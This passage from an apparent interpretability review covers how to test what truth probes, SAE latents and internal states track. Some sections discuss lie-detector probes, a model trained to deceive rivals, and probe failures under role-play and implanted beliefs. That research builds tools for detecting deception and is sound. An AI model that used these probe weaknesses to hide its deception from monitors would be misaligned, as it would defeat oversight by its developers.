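The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an ablation removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" might also hurt the model's performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using grammatical number. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that if changing a truth direction makes the model more likely to output "elephant" but no more likely to output "no", the change has affected something unrelated to truth.

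*Misrepresentation* requires that an activation can be wrong about Z. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would alter the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping the probes' predictions for other properties steady. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

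Errors can also favour one label over another. If a network accepts the 20 widely asserted falsehoods and rejects the 20 rarely asserted truths, the label "true" implies 40 misrepresentations, while "widely asserted" implies none. This is a good reason to prefer "widely asserted" only if it was a candidate from the start, because a label invented afterwards can make any network error-free if it is a long enough disjunction.

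### Iterative null-space projection

A popular way to remove a property from activations is iterative null-space projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the activations. In the simplest case it reads one direction **w**, which we can take to have length one.
2. Project each activation **h** onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that the probe ignores. This replaces **h** by **h** − (**w**·**h**)**w**.
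3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again. Repeat until no linear probe can predict Z better than by guessing.
4. Apply all the projections to the network's activations as it runs, and observe the output.

Harding identifies two weaknesses. The method removes only what linear probes can detect, and its inventors found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. So if the output stays the same, the network may still be using Z.

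The other weakness is worse for separating a property from a confound, because projecting out one property can change the scores of probes for other properties. Suppose a truth probe uses the direction (1, 0) and an assertion probe uses (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1, 1), the assertion score is 1.4. Projecting out truth leaves (0, 1), and the assertion score falls to 0.8. If the network then performs worse, the cause could be the loss of truth or the weakening of assertion. Only perpendicular directions avoid this problem, and in superposition they can't all be perpendicular. Harding also points out that the method removes more than her criterion requires, because it leaves the probe's output completely uncertain when an ablation only has to make it less certain.

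Correlated training data can also make the procedure erase more than truth. On the 400 statements, assertion alone predicts truth with 90 per cent accuracy, so a linear probe that can still detect assertion can use it to predict truth, and the procedure has to erase both properties. With 100 statements in each cell of the table, assertion would no longer predict truth and the procedure would not need to remove it, though erasing truth could still weaken assertion if their directions overlap.

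As a precaution, researchers can project out a random subspace of the same size and check that this does less damage. Harding also proposes replacing the projection with small adjustments to the activation that change the prediction for Z, with a penalty for any change in the predictions for rival properties. This addresses the confound directly, but only for the rivals the researchers have listed.

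### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with brains. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine looking for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red. Neurons that respond to red will seem to represent ripeness unless the experimenters include apples that stay green when ripe. To describe the evidence in such cases, Pohl and colleagues distinguish four dimensions. Three of them are statistical. Let *s* be the property of interest, *n* a rival and *r* the internal response. H measures uncertainty in bits, I is mutual information, and a vertical bar means "given":

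Sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*s*)

Specificity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*r*)

Invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) / H(*r* | *s*)

Sensitivity is high when we can infer the property from the response, and specificity is high when we can infer the response from the property. Invariance is high when, once we know the property, the rival property explains none of the remaining variation in the response. The fourth dimension, functionality, is causal because it depends on whether later processing uses the response.

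For the 400 statements, let *r* be the output of the probe that tracks only assertion. Truth and *r* each have 1 bit of entropy, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, so the probe's sensitivity and specificity to truth are both about 0.53. But its invariance to assertion is 0. Its conditional sensitivity, I(*s*; *r* | *n*) / H(*s* | *n*), is also 0 because the probe gives the same output to true and false statements that are equally widely asserted.

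The measures ignore sign, so they can mislead when applied only to the conflict cases. Truth and assertion are exact opposites in those cases, so the output of a network that tracks assertion carries a full bit of information about truth, and its sensitivity to truth is 1, even though every answer is wrong. With equal numbers of statements in all four cells, its sensitivity to truth is 0, as it should be.

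Sensitivity also depends on how finely we describe the property. An earlier preprint, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), gives the example of a response that perfectly predicts whether an apple is ripe enough to eat but poorly predicts its exact degree of ripeness. The response shares the same amount of information with both properties, but it is much less sensitive to the exact degree because that property has more entropy. Its specificity is the same for both, so we could not use specificity alone to determine which description has the right level of detail.

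In real research, the four dimensions can support different conclusions. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items an animal sees, and when experimenters chemically inactivated these neurons in monkeys, the monkeys stopped responding to number. This is good evidence that the brain uses the neurons' response. But Pohl and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which the number an area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. The area may therefore represent a mixture of number and size, and evidence that the brain uses its response doesn't rule this out.

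### What truth probes track

Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to create conflict cases for truth probes. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a 2023 language model, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. It rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent when the researchers added affirmative statements on all the topics and negated statements about companies to the training data.

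These errors help narrow down the rivals. One candidate on Levinstein and Herrmann's list is "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked this would reject every negated statement and score about 50 per cent on them, since about half were true. Scores below 41 per cent suggest that the probes tended to track whether the statement would be true without the "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme version. Probes in layers 4 to 10, trained on affirmative statements, ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, while probes in the middle layers generalised well. But the choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers.

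Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that uses no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident scores that add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The probes satisfied this requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so the probe had mainly learned to detect "not". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring scores to add up to 1 can never isolate truth on its own, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is also 1.

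Recent probes have failed on other kinds of conflict case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) set truth against compliance by asking a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets. They supplied a correct answer that disobeyed the instruction, "(13)", and a wrong answer that obeyed it, "[11]". They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test.

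Most of the same probes had scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the model gave true answers as a helpful assistant and false ones while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone predicted which of those answers were false. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, the score of one probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

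Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that compliance and probability both opposed truth. It scored 1.000 on tests that set truth against compliance, probability and a character's beliefs, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove such confounds. Its score of 0.976 with a shared character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play of this kind. The researchers doubt that their list of confounds is complete. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 with a shared character prompt.

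Correctness is harder to separate from the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether their answers were correct. The two properties conflicted when a model judged a correct answer to be wrong or a wrong answer to be correct. Directions that Lu derived from correctness labels alone tracked the model's judgement in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and film trivia.

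A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that correctness contributes ±α**v** to the activation and self-judgement contributes ±β**u**. The usual contrast, between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong ones that it rejects, gives the direction 2α**v** + 2β**u**. Along this direction, the average score of the wrong but endorsed answers exceeds that of the correct but rejected ones by

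4β²‖**u**‖² − 4α²‖**v**‖²

The larger component therefore determines the order, just as 0.6 outweighed 0.4 in the earlier example. Lu kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

Whether this confound matters depends on the purpose of the probe. Fact-checking requires a probe that tracks truth, but one that tracks the model's own judgement may be better for detecting lies, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also found that truth probes often classified false facts as true after researchers had implanted them by prompting or further training. Some evidence suggests that truth probes do not track every kind of endorsement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), the direction that separated falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods was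 nearly perpendicular to the truth direction.

A probe for the truth can fail even when the truth is still recoverable from the network. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two are opposites. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through training to deceive every rival, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The bit was therefore fully recoverable, although the 0.006 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden or erased it.

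The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have read a retained copy of it that the model did not necessarily use. Jayabahu's results also show that the ally trials do little to constrain a probe. Two probes for one Llama model were both perfectly accurate on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

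Broader training data can also help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types of data together worked on all of them.

### When the separating inputs are missing or strange

If no available input separates two properties, researchers should report both, for example as "tracks truth or the prescribed answer on ally trials". More tests of the same sort will not help. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, when one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference. Before concluding that nothing distinguishes the properties, researchers should therefore ask whether they are missing the right test, as Jayabahu would have been without the rival trials. If no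 possible input would separate the properties, the coarse-grained principle applies and researchers can keep both labels. Harding likewise allows that it may be indeterminate which property the network represents if researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

An intervention might still separate two directions that always vary together. But this creates an activation that no input produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Harding warns that these unusual responses can grow with each layer between the intervention and the output. She suggests checking the next layer's predictions as well as the final output, and comparing the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

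Unusual inputs raise a similar worry. To separate number from size and spacing, neuroscientists show animals patterns of dots that rarely occur in nature, and Pohl and colleagues caution that results from such experiments may not hold outside them. Sums with bracketing instructions also make up little of what a language model normally processes. If the network processes such inputs differently from ordinary statements, its response to them is weak evidence about how it handles those statements.

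Researchers can reduce this doubt by checking whether activations on the conflict cases resemble ordinary ones, and by building several unrelated sets of conflict cases. If the network tracks the same property in every set, the result is less likely to be due to the oddness of any one set. Conflicts that arise without special construction, such as Lu's wrong answers that the model itself produced and endorsed, are better still. If different sets give different results, researchers should keep both properties in the claim about ordinary inputs and state separately what the network does on each unusual set.

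How much the unusual inputs matter also depends on the probe's purpose. A researcher can give them little weight when describing how a model normally processes statements, but not when trying to catch a deceptive model, because deception may be exactly the situation in which the truth differs from the prescribed answer.

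## Testing whether a network treats two internal states alike

Conflict cases help researchers decide which property a state tracks, but not how many different states there are to explain. Two activations almost always differ in some decimal place, and the partition of inputs includes every such difference, even those that have no effect on later layers. Researchers can find the differences that do have an effect by replacing one state with the other and checking whether anything changes.

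### Equivalence by use

Let **a** and **b** be two possible states of the same part of a network, such as one layer's activation at one token. Let *c* be the context, meaning everything else that affects the rest of the run, and let F(**a**, *c*) be the result downstream. The two states are one state for the network, over a set of contexts C, if

F(**a**, *c*) = F(**b**, *c*) for every *c* in C.

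Whether two states are equivalent also depends on the set of contexts, C. Two states might differ only in a part of the activation that later layers use when the user asks for a translation, and at no other time. These states are equivalent if C contains no translation requests, and different if it contains one.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that all later layers read only the first. The states (2, 0) and (2, 5) are then equivalent, because exchanging them changes nothing in any context. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is only

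(2×2 + 0×5) / (2 × √29) ≈ 0.37.

Cosine similarity can also be high for two states that the network treats differently. The states (2, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but a later layer that reads the first coordinate can produce different outputs for them. Researchers who match latents between dictionaries by cosine similarity are therefore comparing directions, which may or may not reflect how the network uses the latents.

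Exact equality is rare in a trained network, so researchers need a tolerance. Suppose two states match if the probabilities they produce for a certain token differ by at most 0.05, and three states produce probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.08, so they don't match. Unlike exact equality, matching within a tolerance isn't transitive, so the tolerance alone doesn't determine how many distinct states there are.

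The test also needs a rule for grouping states, because one state can match two others that don't match each other. If a chain of matches is enough to join a group, all three states belong together, and a long enough chain could group a state that gives the token a probability of 0 with one that gives it 1. If every pair in a group must match, there are two groups, but the state that matches both others could go in either. Fixed probability bins, such as 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.60, give a unique grouping but separate 0.549 from 0.551. Requiring every pair to match seems the best choice when the claim is that members of a group can replace one another. The match should also hold in each context, not just on average, since two states could agree in 99 contexts out of 100 and differ completely in the last.

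### Histories that no continuation separates

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this idea precise for machines that read sequences. Two histories are equivalent under the Myhill–Nerode relation if the same continuations are permitted after both. The smallest machine that follows the rules has one state for each group of equivalent histories.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the relation to test sequence models. They illustrate it with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The permitted moves depend only on how full each column is, so two sequences of moves are equivalent if they fill each column to the same height. Boards that are not equivalent can still permit the same next moves. For one such pair, the shortest continuation that separates the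 boards is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

Equal predictions for the next move are weak evidence that a network treats two internal states alike. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, even though it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues replaced the next-move test with two others. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model permits the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. Because a model gives almost every token some probability, they counted a continuation as permitted only if each of its tokens had a probability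 above 0.01. This fixed-bin rule groups a probability of 0.02 with one of 0.90 but separates 0.009 from 0.011.

Their main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with altered distances, and random walks. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection from the activations 91 to 99 per cent of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the shortest-path model allowed the same continuations after both in only 10 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the random-walk model. The random-walk model also found essentially all the continuations that distinguish different states, while the shortest-path model found 20 per cent of them.

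So the random-walk model made the distinctions that the map requires, along with many unnecessary ones. For half the pairs, it treated the same place as two different places, depending on the taxi's route there. A probe that outputs the same intersection for both routes wouldn't reveal this, because it ignores other differences between the activations. Vafa and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results don't show where the extra distinctions are inside the network.

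The failures mattered when driving conditions changed. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 8 per cent. The random-walk model still completed 74 per cent of its routes when they replaced three quarters of its turns. In a separate experiment, GPT-4, then among the strongest language models, solved every fully specified seating puzzle. But it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often permitted different continuations after two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings.

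### Causal states

Checking only which continuations are permitted is a coarse test for language, because almost any word can follow a given text. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, compares the probabilities of continuations instead. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after one history as after the other.

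Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple process in which this differs from predicting the same next token. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began can work out the following probabilities from what has appeared so far:

| Observed so far | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
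|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

The last row is the easiest to check. A 0 followed by a 1 must be the fixed pair, since a random bit is always followed by 0, so the next token is random and the one after it is always 0. After a 1 followed by a 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The prediction for the next token is the same after all three histories, but an observer who merged them would make worse predictions about the token after that.

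Shai and colleagues describe the ideal observer as tracking a belief state, a probability for each position in the hidden process. They trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. Their clearest test of whether the transformer kept distinctions beyond the next token used a process that produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in distances between their representations in the transformer, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31 per cent.

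The researchers could recover all 36 states only by combining the activations of all layers. The last layer can lose some states because, in a transformer, the final activation at a token only has to produce the next-token prediction, while later tokens read the earlier layers. Two states can therefore be equivalent in the last layer but different in earlier layers. An exchange test in a middle layer should let the model continue for many tokens and compare the probabilities throughout.

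These results show what a regression can recover from the activations, but Shai and colleagues didn't establish how the transformers update the states. The processes also had only three to five hidden states. Later work has extended the findings to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and a 2026 paper by Matthew Levinson looked for belief geometries with SAEs. Even in the small transformers, belief states don't supply a list of features. Shai and colleagues point out that one belief state may involve several features and one feature may recur in several belief states.

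### What ablation and interchange can miss

Features are usually parts of states, so researchers must change one part and leave the rest unchanged. They can ablate the part, or they can use an interchange intervention, in which they record the part's value while the network runs on one input and insert it into a run on another. If a direction encodes only a city's country, inserting its value for Tokyo into a run on a prompt about Paris should change the model's answer about the country to Japan but not its answer about the population.

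Ablation is better at showing whether a part matters than whether two parts are the same. Removing either of two latents might lower a model's accuracy by five points, even though one removal affects questions about France and the other affects questions about chemistry. An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, because other components that normally do nothing sometimes take over when researchers remove the usual one.

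Interchange gives more specific evidence, but it can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network whose hidden layer and output, for an input number *x*, are

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)  and  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The network returns *x*. It does so through *h*₃, because the output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is 0 for every input. If we transfer the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, from a run with input 3 to a run with input 1, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output changes from 1 to 3. The transfer works perfectly, even though the direction excludes *h*₃, the only coordinate that normally carries the signal to the output.

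The direction combines two coordinates. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary on real inputs. Moving along the direction uses the variation in the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are somewhat artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In a large model, such a rotation would have to mix components that the architecture keeps separate.

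They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, the model should supply "Mary" as the next word. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared when they exchanged values along it. Exchanging values along a direction in one block of neurons removed 46.7 per cent of the preference. Exchanging the activity of the entire block strengthened the preference by 8 per cent, which would be surprising if the block really carried the order of the names.

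At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in this block have no effect on later parts of the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where other evidence suggested that the information did pass. The effect fell from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, still enough to reverse the model's preference on average. It is therefore useful to repeat the exchange without the dimensions that don't affect later layers, at least where researchers can identify them.

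### States the network never produces

No input to the toy network can produce the patched state (2, 1, 1), since its second coordinate is not 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions create states outside a network's natural range. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence, which doesn't affect the rest of the network, from pernicious divergence, which switches on pathways the network doesn't normally use.

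Researchers now often report how far an intervention moves the state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its altered activations with the variation among about 3,000 ordinary trials. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the displacement was at most 0.60 of the natural spread between prompts.

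The size of a displacement alone can't show whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious, though a small displacement is reassuring. In the toy network, moving from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 1) leaves the output at 1, while moving the same distance from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) raises it to 3. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes finding a principled way to tell the two kinds of divergence apart as an open problem.

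Similarly, an exchange that leaves behaviour unchanged does not establish that the network treats the two states alike, because it may have moved the state in a direction that has no effect in the contexts tested but would have one in others. For this reason, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* reports both the size of the displacement and the behaviour, and researchers who claim that two states are equivalent should vary the context as well as the states. Exchanging complete activations produced by real inputs reduces the problem, although a natural activation can still form an unnatural combination with its new context.

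### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that states play the same role in an algorithm, such as indicating that both names are in the order A, B. They first have to say which part of the activation corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. In distributed alignment search, a popular method, they train an alignment map that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, exchange some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of exchanges after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

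The map is usually a rotation, which preserves lengths and straight lines. The method's definition doesn't require this, but in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, so a fit is uninformative. The proof needs a few mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

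If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the states it groups together need not have anything in common for the network.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and researchers might never find it by training on limited data. But Sutter and colleagues found good maps easily in experiments. They used the task with the two names and an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. They fitted highly flexible maps to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the maps reached essentially perfect accuracy on held-out examples even for models with random, untrained weights. Rotations came close to this accuracy only on the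 largest model after it had finished training.

What an alignment shows about a network therefore depends on which maps the researchers allowed. A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that also succeeds, success on the trained network shows little about what it learned. Restricting the maps to rotations prevents the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in straight directions, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

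Restrictions don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different subspaces of it. A successful exchange in one subspace therefore doesn't show that a variable is only there. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which interventions they allow and which explanations those interventions can't distinguish. If the exchanges tried so far can't distinguish between two subspaces as the location of a variable, the claim should cover both.

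### Training a dictionary on effects

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct differences that the network never uses. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is either 0 or 2, the second is independently either 0 or 5, and later layers read only the first. The SAE needs a latent for each coordinate, because leaving out the second adds 25 to the squared error whenever that coordinate is 5. Training will probably prioritize the second coordinate over the first, because its nonzero value is larger.

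An end-to-end SAE replaces the reconstruction error with a penalty on the change in the model's output. If *p* is the model's usual distribution over next tokens and *p̂* is its distribution when the reconstruction takes the activation's place, training minimises, on average,

KL(*p* ‖ *p̂*) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, dropping the latent for the second coordinate doesn't increase the divergence and reduces the sparsity penalty, so the best dictionary has one latent where the ordinary SAE has two. The same seems to happen in real models. When Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, their SAEs explained more of a language model's performance than ordinary ones did, while using fewer latents in total and having fewer active at once.

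This is a good reason to think that some latents in an ordinary dictionary describe the data and not the computation. But training on effects doesn't always determine how finely to divide features. In the example of the red and blue eggs and cubes, a dictionary of properties and a dictionary of objects both reconstruct the activations exactly, so replacing the activations with either reconstruction leaves the output unchanged. The first term of the loss is zero for both, and the sparsity penalty still favours the object dictionary, even if the network computes with colour and shape.

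The method also shares the weakness of interchange tests, because a reconstruction could produce the right output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Penalising changes in later layers as well as in the output makes this less likely. If the training text contains no translations, the dictionary can omit whatever the model uses only for translating.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

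The tests so far compare two states in the same context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to test whether a single latent has the same effect across many contexts.

For a context *c*, let **z** be the list of active latents and D the decoder. FEGA runs the rest of the model twice, once on the full reconstruction D(**z**) and once on the reconstruction without latent *j*. The effect of removing the latent is

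Δⱼ(*c*) = φ(D(**z** − zⱼ**e**ⱼ)) − φ(D(**z**)),

where **e**ⱼ is a list with 1 in position *j* and 0 elsewhere, and φ gives the model's logits, the scores for every possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. Both runs start from a reconstruction so that the SAE's own errors don't count as effects of the latent. The immediate change to the activation always points along the latent's decoder direction. Any variation in the direction of Δⱼ therefore comes from what later layers do with it.

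FEGA scales each effect to length one, giving directions **v**₁ to **v**ₙ for *n* contexts, and averages the similarity of all pairs:

C = (sum of **v**ᵢ·**v**ₖ over all *i* ≠ *k*) / *n*(*n* − 1).

If C is at least 0.80, removing the latent has nearly the same kind of effect everywhere, and FEGA labels the effects a directed ray. C can be low for several reasons. For example, if two effects point one way and two point the opposite way, C is −⅓, even though all four lie along a single line. FEGA therefore also checks for opposite effects on one line, for several separate clusters of directions, and for effects that stay within a few dimensions, before or after subtracting the average direction. If none of these fits, it labels the effects diffuse or leaves their geometry undefined.

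Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They expected what they call value-like latents to differ from pointer-like ones. In programming, a pointer stores the location of a value. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, while a pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies.

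They used five tasks to find the two kinds:

- *Literal Sequence Copying*: the prompt repeats a random series of words, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time.
- *Word Content*: the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary pairs of words, and the model has to label a new list that contains one of the pairs.
- *PrOntoQA*: the model applies rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
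- *Token Translation*: after a few examples, the model translates a new word, which requires both the pattern in the prompt and knowledge of the language.
- *RAVEL*: the model names the country of a city from what it learned in training.

For the first four tasks, the researchers selected latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples and stayed active across different words and prompts. Removing these latents together lowered accuracy far more than removing equally active latents chosen at random. Removing nine latents from a Top-k SAE reduced accuracy on Word Content from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing random sets reduced it to 93.6 per cent on average. For RAVEL, the researchers searched for latents that can change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its other answers. None of the latents from the first four tasks appeared in the RAVEL sets.

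The table shows the number of selected latents by the geometry of their effects. It excludes the RAVEL latents with too few usable contexts. Matryoshka SAEs, in the last row, learn several dictionaries at once, with each smaller one contained in the next larger one.

| Latents | Total | Directed ray | Few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt-based tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |
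| RAVEL, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| RAVEL, Top-k SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| RAVEL, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country latents and 3 of the 239 latents from the prompt-based tasks had effects with a single direction. The two groups differ mainly in how often effects were confined to a few dimensions. This was true of between 14 and 36 per cent of the country latents, depending on the SAE, but only about 1 per cent of the prompt-based ones. So even a latent that reliably helps the model recall a country usually can't be used to turn one output up or down.

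The difference between the groups is less certain than the finding that directed rays are rare. Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups by different procedures, and many latents in both had no defined geometry. They also studied one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent. A latent whose effects look diffuse at the output might have more regular effects a layer or two after the SAE, where FEGA didn't measure them.

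### Is a feature with varying effects still one feature?

It might seem that a latent which raises the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another must be two features. But suppose that the correct word to copy is "apple" in the first prompt and "car" in the second. Removing the latent changes the scores of the two words by

(−2, 0) in the first prompt and (0, −2) in the second.

These effects are perpendicular, so C is 0. If we instead list the score of the word to be copied first and the score of the other word second, the effect is (−2, 0) in both prompts, and C is 1. The latent is the same in both calculations. C changes because we first describe the latent's effects in terms of particular words, and then in terms of which word is to be copied.

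Equivalence by use gives the same answer. It compares two states within each context and doesn't require a state to have the same effect in every context. A latent's role is the whole rule that maps contexts to effects, so a latent with one rule is one feature by role, even if its effects look scattered. This also explains how the latents from the prompt-based tasks could matter so much for accuracy while having almost no consistent direction of effect.

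A rule with enough exceptions can fit any collection of effects, just as a long enough disjunction can make any label fit a network's behaviour. Researchers should therefore state the rule first and then check it on new contexts. For example, the rule "supports the word that followed the earlier occurrence" predicts what removing the latent will do to a prompt about violins. If the rule holds only for lists of words, and the latent does something unrelated in computer code, there is a reasonable case that two features share the latent. Separate clusters of effects would hint at this, though Hoang and colleagues warn that differences between prompt templates can also produce clusters.

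Internal states that have the same effect on an output may still represent different features. For example, one latent might be active for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Louvre, and both might raise the score of "France". But the latents represent different buildings, so their effects would differ on a question about height.

### Six levels of claim

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what they are claiming about the feature. In their review of superposition, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate six levels:

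1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a predictor without access to it.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
3. **Identification.** The method recovers the feature's actual direction, apart from its scale, its sign and the order in which features are listed.
4. **Functional substitution.** The model behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
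5. **Causal deployment.** Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researchers claim.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The account predicts the results of interventions that the researchers didn't use to construct it.

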